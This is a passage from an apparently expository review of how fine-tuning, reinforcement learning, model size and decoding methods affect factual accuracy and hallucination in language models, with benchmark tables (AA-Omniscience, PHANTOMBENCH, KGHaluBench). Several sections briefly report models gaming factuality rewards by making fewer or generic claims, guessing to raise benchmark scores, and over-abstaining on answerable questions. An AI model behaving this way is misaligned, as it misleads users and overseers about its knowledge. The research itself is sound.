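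In the last row, the preferred texts were more accurate than the rejected ones, yet training on these pairs increased the number of false statements by almost half compared with supervised training on the same kind of text. The model made about ten more claims per biography, and fewer of them were correct. It had probably learned to write in as much detail as someone with the documents in front of them, without learning the necessary facts about new people.

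Lin, Gao and colleagues then applied this lesson to a general assistant based on Llama 2 70B. In the supervised stage, they kept human-written responses for creative and other non-factual requests, but used the base model's own responses for factual ones. In the preference stage, they sampled four responses to each factual request, checked the claims against retrieved evidence, and paired the most accurate response with the least accurate. They discarded pairs in which one response followed the instruction much better than the other, and added ordinary preference pairs for instruction-following.

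| Llama 2 70B, biographies | Correct statements | False statements | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with sample biographies | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 |
| Supervised, human responses | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| Supervised and preference training, standard | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |
| Supervised and preference training, FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9 |
| Meta's chat model | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2 |

FLAME produced slightly more correct statements than standard training and 19% fewer false ones, and a judge rated the two about equally helpful. The comparison between Meta's chat model and the base model of the same size is more relevant to emulated fine-tuning. The chat model made more than three times as many false statements and about 50% more correct ones. Part of this gap comes from the sample biographies, which showed the base model how long an answer should be. But ordinary preference training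 also increased both numbers when Lin, Gao and colleagues did it themselves, which they attribute to rewards that favour long, detailed responses.

### Rewards for long answers

The methods of 2023 and 2024 trained models on a fixed set of pairs. Newer work mostly uses reinforcement learning, which scores responses the model generates during training. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several responses to a prompt, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

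A model can exploit a reward for precision alone by making fewer claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw responses become much shorter under such a reward. Rewarding the number of correct facts as well didn't fully solve the problem. Asked about the attorney Leon Wildes, one model said that he practised immigration law and continued with a long list of accurate facts about immigration law. They therefore combined three terms:

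$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,R$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims, $T$ is the total number of claims, and $R$ is 1 if a judge prefers the response to one from the starting model and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail and the third keeps the answer relevant. The hallucination rate (here, the share of claims that are false) fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points over six sets of prompts. The responses also contained 23% more correct facts, so the improvement didn't come just from making fewer claims.

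*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same tendency to avoid errors by giving less information. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this tendency by basing the reward on facts that the base model can already state correctly. This design assumes that training should bring out stored knowledge rather than add to it.

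### Does rewarding correct answers improve recall?

Short questions give a cleaner test of recall. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three tuned models of 7B or 8B parameters with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in training.

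| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA (includes obscure subjects) | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

Supervised training on the same questions gave much smaller gains on Natural Questions, and slightly lowered Llama's score. A language model judged whether answers matched in meaning, so these gains don't depend on exact wording as the older Natural Questions scores did. The same judge supplied the training reward, but in a check of 200 answers it never accepted one that people had rejected. Some of the gain may still come from learning what kind of answer a dataset expects, but not all of it, because training on one dataset also improved scores on others, apart from SimpleQA.

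To see where the new correct answers came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question before training. Among questions from the Natural Questions dataset that the models had first answered wrongly, training fixed about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples, but only 6% to 13% of those with none. After training, one or two attempts were as likely to include the right answer as 16 or 32 attempts had been before.

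The hardest training questions were the most useful. Questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 samples were only about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone gave 83% of the full improvement, compared with 31% for an equal number of easy questions. The training method probably explains why this result seems to contradict the finding that unknown facts are harmful. Supervised training makes a model reproduce an answer whether or not it has any basis for it, while reinforcement learning can reward only an answer that the model has produced itself.

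The arithmetic of GRPO also gives rare successes more weight. If a share $p$ of the responses in a group is correct, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives each correct response a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

A correct answer gets a weight of 2.6 if it is the only correct one of eight, and 0.4 if seven of the eight are correct. If none is correct, there is nothing to reinforce, which is probably why training on SimpleQA achieved so little.

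### Reasoning as a way to reach stored facts

Reasoning helps models recall even simple facts, such as a person's birthplace. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 models that can answer with or without writing out reasoning first, so the stored knowledge is the same either way. With reasoning on, the models were more likely to find the correct answer in one attempt, and the advantage remained with 100 attempts. Reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions that Qwen3 32B answered correctly at least once on a corrected version of SimpleQA.

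Part of the benefit came from the extra computation. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times raised its accuracy on SimpleQA from 20.6% to 26.2%. The content of the reasoning mattered more. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the benefit. Recalling related facts apparently makes the right one easier to produce. But reasoning that contained false facts more often led to a false answer.

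Other papers also find that reasoning training improves access to stored facts. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) report better recall in reasoning models than in instruction-tuned versions across five model families. A prompt that led the instruction-tuned models through a topic step by step closed most of the gap, so those models must already have stored much of the knowledge they had failed to recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt slightly improved recall in models that already reasoned by default. They take this as a sign that training on mathematics and code hadn't taught the models to reason about facts as well as they could.

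But reasoning models are not more factual on every measure. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's long answers had a hallucination rate 10 points higher than those of DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, Li and Ng (2025) compared several such pairs on three other benchmarks and also found more errors after reasoning training. On one of these benchmarks, which supplies the candidate answers, most of the errors they examined came from incorrect reasoning steps, not from failures to recall a fact. A model can therefore get better at retrieving an answer but worse at avoiding false statements.

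### Side effects of right-or-wrong rewards

A reward that only separates right answers from wrong ones gives no credit for abstaining. According to *KARL* (2026), training with such a reward made Llama 3.1 8B more accurate on Natural Questions but eliminated abstention. The obvious remedy is to reward abstaining more than a wrong answer but less than a right one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of this reward controls the trade-off, and that a moderate value can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy.

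With GRPO, the size of the reward for abstaining doesn't always matter. *KARL* points out that for many questions the group contains only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstentions then score above the group's average however small their reward is, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reward's size. If two of eight responses abstain and the rest are wrong, each abstention has a weight of 1.7 whether its reward is slightly or much higher than that of a wrong answer. A model can thus learn to abstain on difficult questions before it has had the chance to find the correct answer. *KARL* therefore trains in two stages, first exploring what the model can answer and then adjusting how often it abstains.

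Rewarding the final answer also reinforces everything the model wrote before it. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) took false statements from reasoning that had ended in a correct answer, turned each into a multiple-choice question, and measured how often six models chose the false statement before and after training on that reasoning. The rate rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements on questions outside the training set.

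Whether the model had retracted the statement before answering made almost no difference. When "None of the above" was available, the models also became 7 points less likely to choose it. The effect was strongest for the hardest questions, where GRPO gives a correct response the most weight. The rare successes that improve recall most therefore also do the most to entrench false statements. Choosing a false option doesn't mean that a model would assert it unprompted, but the researchers also measured the statements' probability directly and found that it had increased.

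### How much the pretraining view can explain

Supporters of the pretraining view can reply that fine-tuning changes which stored facts a model produces, not which facts it stores. This is probably right for the improvements in recall. Yang and colleagues tested facts that weren't in the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning can't have supplied the answers. Tian and colleagues built their preference pairs from a 7B model's own writing about people who weren't in the test. In *FLAME*, fine-tuning a model on text containing facts it lacked made it less accurate, while fine-tuning it on a selection of its own biographies made it more accurate. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

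Yang and colleagues also point out that the untrained models nearly caught up when allowed 256 attempts per question. This is weaker support, because with that many attempts a model can find the right answer by luck, without having stored the fact. A model that guesses at random among 100 possible years has a 92% chance of naming the right one at least once in 256 attempts.

The damage from fine-tuning is harder to reconcile with the claim that it *only* brings out stored knowledge. PaLM 2 did eventually memorise the unknown facts, but slowly, and it did worse on other facts as a result. In Atmakuru and Goyal's experiment, the models had generated the false statements, so training may have only amplified something already present. If training amplifies true and false statements alike, though, it brings out whatever the model tends to write, and only some of that is knowledge.

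Even where the reply succeeds, fine-tuning still matters a great deal for how many questions a model answers correctly. Yang and colleagues repeated their experiment on Natural Questions with larger Qwen2.5 models:

| Size | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 21.4% | 34.1% | 12.7 |
| 14B | 25.2% | 41.9% | 16.6 |
| 32B | 27.9% | 42.1% | 14.1 |
| 72B | 34.6% | 49.6% | 15.0 |

After reinforcement learning, the 7B model scored almost as high as the 72B model had before it. An accuracy gap between a small and a large model may therefore reflect how well each retrieves facts as much as how many it has stored. But better retrieval did not make up for size when both models had the same training, since the 72B model led by 13 points before reinforcement learning and 15 points afterwards.

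## Size, accuracy and false answers in released models

In controlled experiments, larger models recall more facts after the same training, while fine-tuning strongly affects what a model does when it has no fact to recall. Released models, many of them much larger, allow a rougher check. If the same is true of them, accuracy on factual questions should rise with size, while the tendency to give false answers should depend more on how developers trained a model than on its size. Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this, although part of the pattern comes from how the benchmarks define a hallucination rate.

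### AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, released a large test of how well models recall facts and abstain when they don't know the answer. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and a filter kept those that were difficult for leading models and had one short, exact answer. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, which must be given to one decimal place.

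The models have no documents or search tools, so they must answer from what they have stored. Their instructions ask for just the answer, and add that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. A grading model then sorts the responses into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and abstained ($a$), which gives three scores:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}\qquad \text{index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

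Accuracy measures recall. The hallucination rate is the share of questions on which a model made a false statement, out of those it did not get right. The index adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so it is zero when the two are equally common. A model that declined every question would also score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025.

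Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, but the hallucination rate did not reliably fall. Some small models, including Nvidia's 9B Nemotron Nano, scored better on the index than models of similar or larger size. Artificial Analysis (2025) also suggested that size explained why xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy at launch, citing Elon Musk's statement that it had 3 trillion parameters.

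The table compares four models from the 2025 paper with two current ones. Artificial Analysis published some of these figures. The rest are calculated from the formulas, so they are approximate.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or abstained | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
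| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), newer questions | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), newer questions | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5, but also less than half as many wrong ones. Its hallucination rate was low because it often declined to answer. When the models did answer, Haiku was right about 42% of the time and GPT-5 about 44%, leaving out partly correct answers, so Haiku's answers were no more trustworthy.

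The newer questions are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that drops questions that had become too easy. At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, at 54. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It wasn't among the top three on the index, where third place scored 46, so its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. The most accurate model therefore still isn't the one with the lowest hallucination rate, and the two differ in accuracy by at least about 20 points.

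Both scores have improved quickly. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a best accuracy of 57% and a lowest hallucination rate of 17% on the older questions.

### How more knowledge can raise the hallucination rate

The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so it can rise when a model learns more. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%. If a larger version learns the answers to 20 of the questions the smaller one abstained on, it gives 60 correct answers and still 30 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is then 30 out of 40, or 75%, although it makes no additional false statements.

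The opposite can happen too, if the new knowledge replaces wrong answers. But the remaining questions are always ones the model couldn't answer, and a more knowledgeable model may find it harder to recognise that these are beyond its knowledge. So users of larger models may see fewer false answers even when the rate doesn't fall with size. Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is only 12 points below GPT-5's, but it gave wrong answers to 22% of the questions and GPT-5 to 49%, even though Fable faced the harder set.

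The hallucination rate is still the more relevant number for working out what each stage of training contributes, because it comes closer to isolating what a model does when it lacks an answer. A cleaner comparison would use models that know the same amount, or questions that have no answer.

### Similar knowledge, different rates of false answers

In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) come close to comparing models with equal knowledge. They pick subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and ask a model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, birthplace and children. A small language model identifies abstentions. The software then compares each remaining response with the subject's Wikipedia description, by meaning and by shared words. It counts the response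 as a hallucination if the two are too different. Otherwise, it labels the response "aligned" and checks for the three facts.

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave aligned responses 38.80% of the time, but Llama hallucinated in 30.00% of its responses and Gemma in 58.67%. The table also includes two larger Llama models, whose values in the first two columns are calculated from the published rates.

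| Model | Aligned | Hallucinated | Abstained | Requested facts wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2% | 25.4% | 6.4% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55.4% | 6.8% | 37.9% | 27.5% |

The first three columns add up to 100%, so if two models are aligned equally often, the one that hallucinates less must abstain more by the same amount. The experimental finding is that two models of nearly the same size, with similar scores for general and detailed knowledge, differ so much in how often they abstain.

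But their knowledge might not be exactly equal. A model loses an aligned response when it abstains despite having the relevant knowledge, so Llama 3.1 8B's score could understate its knowledge. The 405B model gave fewer aligned responses than the 70B model, despite doing slightly better on the requested facts, because it abstained more often. The abstention rate was 31% for the 8B model, 6% for the 70B and 38% for the 405B, which is hard to explain by size.

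Robertson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate that falls steeply with size, averaging 54.75% for models of 8B to 32B and 11.91% for larger proprietary models. This doesn't contradict Jackson and colleagues, because the KGHaluBench rate leaves out abstentions but includes aligned responses. It therefore falls as a model recognises more subjects, even if the model guesses just as readily about the others. The automatic check of whether a response matched its subject is also fairly rough, agreeing with human judgments 79% of the time.

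### Names of things that don't exist

A model can't use knowledge to answer a question about something that doesn't exist. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, built more than 60,000 plausible names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" or "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names that never appeared in a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens. They asked tuned models whether each thing existed, what it meant, when it dated from, and where it happened or was discovered. They counted any response other than an abstention as a hallucination.

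The table gives three of each model's eight results and the average of all eight. "Terms" are invented technical expressions, and "entities" are invented events, works and places.

| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Entities: where? | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 16.8% | 22.8% | 33.3% | 21.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4.1% | 8.9% | 24.8% | 13.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 18.6% | 8.9% |
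| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% | 16.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 3.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate generally fell with size up to 14B, then rose sharply at 32B. The 32B model did worse than the 14B model on all eight measures, but worse than the 1.7B model on only three. The 70B Llama model did worse than the 8B Llama model on seven of the eight.

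When asked directly whether a term existed, Qwen 3 32B did almost as well as the 14B version, and Llama 3 70B did better than the 8B version. Both larger models failed much more often when the question assumed the term existed. This looks more like a greater tendency to go along with the user than a lack of knowledge, and tuning can affect that tendency. But larger models may also be better at finding a plausible meaning in a compound of familiar words, which would be an effect of size.

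Models of similar size differed even more. Across the full benchmark, six models with 7B to 12B parameters had average hallucination rates between 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Further training for a profession could lower or raise the rate in models of the same size. A 4B Gemma model specialised for medicine hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version. A 7B Mistral model specialised for law hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general version.

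A low score on this benchmark can also come from excessive caution. The models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common real names. The benchmark is still informative about real questions, because a model's abstention rate on invented names correlated well with its rate on rare real names (0.76), though much less with its rate on common ones (0.32).

### Frequent abstention from 0.9B to 375B

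The technical report *Jais 3* (2026) describes six open Arabic and English models, which Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and two companies developed by training existing models further. It contains one of the clearest examples of frequent abstention across a wide range of model sizes. The developers produced all the figures themselves, apparently using the 600 public AA-Omniscience questions and their own grading model, so the scores aren't comparable with those from Artificial Analysis.

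| Jais 3 model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Hallucination rate on SimpleQA-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 4.8% | 14.2% | 14.9% | 19.6% |
| 3.7B | 15.2% | 25.2% | 29.7% | 12.4% |
| 7B | 14.8% | 16.0% | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| 32B | 15.2% | 12.2% | 14.3% | 8.6% |
| 36B | 16.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 10.6% |
| 375B | 20.5% | 13.8% | 17.4% | 6.5% |

On AA-Omniscience (the first three columns), the largest model is four times as accurate as the smallest, though accuracy hardly changes between 3.7B and 36B. The hallucination rate shows no clear trend with size. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA with 1,000 questions, larger models abstain somewhat more reliably, but even the smallest abstains on 80% of the questions it doesn't get right.

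These results hold only when the models reason at length before answering. At the low-effort setting, every Jais 3 model abstained on less than 3% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions it did not answer correctly. The 375B model's hallucination rate on that test therefore rises from 6.5% with long reasoning to more than 97% at low effort, with the same parameters. The low-effort models also scored higher on a measure that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones, because they answered far more often. With long reasoning, the models seem to abstain on some questions they could have answered correctly.

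In the developers' tests of other models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's 550B Nemotron 3 Ultra had almost equal accuracy on AA-Omniscience (25.5% and 25.7%), but their hallucination rates were 80% and 17%. Nemotron's hallucination rate on SimpleQA-Verified was 97%, so its low rate on AA-Omniscience may not reflect a general ability to recognise what it doesn't know. The AA-Omniscience instruction to admit ignorance may explain part of the difference between Nemotron's two rates.

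### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain false answers in two steps, one for each stage of training. The argument about pretraining starts from an easier task, classifying statements as true or false. We can use any language model as a classifier by counting a statement as true when the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that never generated falsehoods would be an excellent classifier. So nobody could build an error-free model from training data that isn't enough to build a good classifier.

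They make this precise by testing the judge on a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones. Leaving out correction terms, which are small when a question has many possible wrong answers and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, they prove that

$$\text{error rate in generating}\;\ge\;2\times\text{error rate in judging}$$

A network can learn to judge facts that follow a pattern, such as correct spelling, so the bound still allows a generator to make few errors on them. Networks make many mistakes when judging arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which means a generator must also make many mistakes when stating them.

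A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but pretraining would penalise it for imitating its training text poorly.

The second step is about why fine-tuning doesn't remove these errors. Suppose a wrong answer costs $k$ points, a correct one earns 1 and an abstention earns nothing. A model with probability $q$ of being right gains on average from answering if

$$q-k(1-q)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

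Most benchmarks don't penalise errors ($k=0$), so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the ones that guess. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to penalise errors and state the required confidence in each question. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

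The AA-Omniscience index uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, but its prompt states only that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. This doesn't specify whether a model with 40% confidence should answer. Some of the variation between models may come from how they interpret that instruction.

The incentive has also reached a widely used overall ranking, though with a small weight. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. A hypothetical model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and 12% wrongly, and abstains on the rest, would earn 6 points for accuracy and 3.5 for its non-hallucination rate of 70%. If it also answered another 10% of the questions with a 50% chance of being right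 on each, its accuracy would rise to 65%, but its total would fall from 9.5 to 9.1. With an 80% chance on each, its total would rise slightly to 9.6. This scoring rewards answers that are likely to be right and penalizes even-odds guesses, while accuracy alone would reward both.

The mathematics of the incentive is simple and hard to dispute, but it is less certain how much benchmark scores influence developers' choices. The lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 17% to 4% between April and November 2026, as we would expect if developers respond to a benchmark that penalises errors. However, customers also dislike false answers, and the benchmark's questions changed during that period. Grading also can't be the whole explanation for false answers, since the experiments on preference training found that human raters and reward models can favour detailed, confident answers without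 any benchmark.

### Why these are only correlations

Released models differ in their training data, architecture and tuning as well as in size, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of any one factor. Companies often don't disclose the sizes of their proprietary models, so comparing Claude 4.5 Haiku with GPT-5 doesn't test the effect of size. The comparison shows that higher accuracy doesn't always come with a lower hallucination rate, but not why.

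Comparing sizes within a family is better, but the models can still differ in more than size. Jais 3 builds on the K2 Horizon family, whose developers trained the 0.9B model on 5 trillion tokens, the models from 3.7B to 36B on about 22 trillion, and the 375B model on about 15 trillion. They also gave only the small models an extra stage of preference training to stop them from repeating themselves. Two of the six models activate only part of their parameters for each token, so their "size" can mean either total or active parameters.

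The link between size and accuracy is the more secure finding, because it appears across many open-weight models and agrees with experiments in which models of different sizes had the same fine-tuning. The evidence that tuning controls false answers is more indirect. Models of similar size differ greatly in how often they give false answers, which rules out size as the main cause, but the differences could come from pretraining data instead of tuning. The Jais 3 developers say they did not isolate which part of training makes their models abstain. They have released checkpoints from every training stage at all six sizes, so other researchers could test them to find where abstention begins.

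## What decoding-time methods can and cannot fix

People who use a released model usually can't retrain it, but if they can see its logits they can change how it chooses tokens. Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning are two of many methods that do this. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews 116 works, of which 23 change token scores, and 13 of those date from 2025 or 2026. Many of these methods score each candidate token $w$ in the same way:

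$$a\log p_{+}(w)-b\log p_{-}(w)$$

Here $p_{+}$ is the prediction that the developer prefers, $p_{-}$ is a reference prediction (usually a worse one), and $a$ and $b$ are weights.

For factual accuracy, what matters is the odds between the right token and a plausible wrong one. Let $L_{+}$ and $L_{-}$ be the log-odds of right over wrong under the two predictions. If $a=1+b$, the new log-odds are

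$$L_{+}+b\,(L_{+}-L_{-})$$

The subtraction helps only if the preferred model favours the right answer more strongly than the reference model does. If a large model and a small one favour Canberra equally strongly as the capital of Australia, the small model is useless as a reference for that question, even if it writes much worse.

### Extrapolating from two sizes to a larger one

Contrastive decoding subtracts the logits of a small base model from those of a larger model. Li, Holtzman and colleagues justified this by saying that small models show the faults of large ones more strongly. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact account, in which the subtraction predicts the logits of a much larger model that nobody has trained.

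They write the method as $B-b/T$, where $B$ and $b$ are the logits of the large and small base models and $T$ is a temperature above 1 for the small one. The expression can be rearranged:

$$B-\frac{b}{T}=\left(1-\frac1T\right)\left[B+\frac{B-b}{T-1}\right]$$

The factor outside the bracket is the same for every token, so it changes only the temperature of the result. Inside the bracket is the large model's logit plus a multiple of the change from small to large. Now assume that each token's logit follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. Continuing along that line past the large model gives exactly the bracket, at a size $S$ where

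$$\log S=\log S_B+\frac{\log S_B-\log S_b}{T-1}$$

For the Pythia models with 6.9B and 70M parameters that Chang and colleagues used, $T=2$ corresponds to a hypothetical model with about 680 billion parameters, $T=4$ to one with 32 billion and $T=10$ to one with 11.5 billion. As $T$ approaches 1, the hypothetical model's size grows without limit, so the proof doesn't cover the plain subtraction $B-b$.

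The algebra is correct, but two points always lie on a straight line, and the proof can't guarantee that a real larger model would lie on it too. For easy answers it often won't. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the clues in a question point to bees. Both models know this, but only the large one has noticed that "Invertebrates" is also possible. With invented logits:

| Next token | Small model | Large model | Contrast, $T=2$ | Contrast, $T=4$ |
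|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 8 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Invertebrates | 2 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

The large model alone gives "Bees" about 7 times the probability of "Invertebrates". At $T=2$, contrastive decoding ranks "Invertebrates" higher, because its logit rose by 5 from the small model to the large one, while the logit of "Bees" rose by only 1. Chang and colleagues call this "obvious blindness". A higher $T$ extrapolates less and avoids the mistake here, which may be why the best temperature differs between tasks.

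The two models should also have similar training data. If the small model's data made it much more likely to mention Biden than Trump, subtracting its scores would push the output toward Trump even in a sentence about who was president from 2021 to 2024.

Ordinary up-scaling avoids obvious blindness because it adds a tuned small model back. If tuning leaves the small model's log-odds for "Bees" at 6, the up-scaled log-odds are $2+6-6=2$, the same as in the large base model. This protection weakens if a developer amplifies the scale difference. In this example, the two answers are equally likely at an amplification of 1.5, and "Invertebrates" is more likely above that.

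### Correcting the extrapolation

Chang and colleagues' remedy, asymptotic probability decoding, uses models of intermediate sizes and extrapolates probabilities instead of logits. A probability can't rise above 1, so its curve has to flatten. For a token whose probability falls with size, they fit

$$p(s)=p_\infty+c\,e^{-k(s-s_0)}$$

where $s$ is the logarithm of model size and $p_\infty$ is the probability that an infinitely large model would give. For a token whose probability rises, they fit the same curve to $1-p$. Running every size of model for each token would be slow, so they fine-tune the smallest model until subtracting its logits produces approximately $p_\infty$. Generating text then costs no more than contrastive decoding.

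On prompts from Wikipedia, the correction reduced the share of generated names that didn't appear in the relevant articles. With one set of sampling settings, the share fell from 36.0% under contrastive decoding to 32.3% for OPT 6.7B, and from 40.9% to 40.0% for Pythia 6.9B. But the share of continuations with severe repetition roughly doubled, from 2.5% to 5.2% for OPT and from 1.5% to 2.7% for Pythia.

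The researchers also tested Pythia on commonsense and science questions. These are the percentages answered correctly:

| Questions | 6.9B alone | Contrastive decoding | Corrected version | 12B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 67.1 | 68.5 | 66.0 |
| QASC, with relevant facts in the prompt | 85.6 | 86.2 | 87.4 | 84.5 |
| QASC, question only | 62.1 | 63.3 | 63.2 | 63.0 |
| ARC | 69.2 | 69.9 | 69.8 | 71.9 |
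| SocialIQA | 66.2 | 68.8 | 69.1 | 69.1 |

The correction improved on contrastive decoding by 1.2 points when the QASC prompt already contained the relevant facts, and not at all when the prompt contained only the question. We would expect this if the correction mainly restores obvious answers that the subtraction had suppressed. The test also left out every question whose correct answer wasn't among the large model's 20 most likely tokens, so it can't show that either method finds answers to which the model gave very low probability.

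Two other papers tested the scale difference on Llama 2 chat models, and the results depended on what they measured. *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used the 7B chat model as the reference for the 13B one, and accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 75.9% to 77.2%. *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) tried the same pair on TruthfulQA, and the share of questions on which the best true answer scored highest fell from 37.8% to 28.2%. Without the subtraction, the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models all scored between 37.6% and 37.8% on this measure, so there was hardly any trend with size to extrapolate.

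### Subtracting a model trained to hallucinate

Zhang and colleagues' own method starts from the idea that the reference should be bad at facts specifically. They had ChatGPT turn true statements into false ones (for example, by moving a conference from Bangkok to Singapore) and fine-tuned a copy of the model on such falsehoods. For TruthfulQA they used 10,000 false answers, and for biographies 3,500 invented life stories. At each token they then computed

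$$\beta\log p(w)-\log p_{\text{false}}(w)$$

where $p_{\text{false}}$ comes from the copy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the contrast. As in contrastive decoding, tokens far less likely than the original model's favourite are excluded, because the copy is still right about grammar and much else.

Suppose the original model favours "Sydney" over "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, with log-odds of −1 for the right answer, and $\beta$ is 2. If training on falsehoods lowers the copy's log-odds to −3, the result is $2(-1)-(-3)=+1$, and the answer becomes correct. If training leaves the copy at −1, the result is still −1. The copy might also learn to avoid whatever the original model treats as true. In this example it could then move toward "Canberra", perhaps to +0.5, and the result would be −2.5, worse than before. So the method should work best where the original model has already partly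 learned the truth.

The table gives results for the Llama 2 7B chat model. Zhang and colleagues measured the TruthfulQA scores, and Jin and colleagues ran the same methods on the two sets of factual questions. The last two rows are baselines. One contrasts layers of a single model, and the other shifts the model's internal activations in a direction learned from TruthfulQA.

| Method | TruthfulQA, best answer first | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
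|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, greedy decoding | 37.6 | 69.7 | 36.3 |
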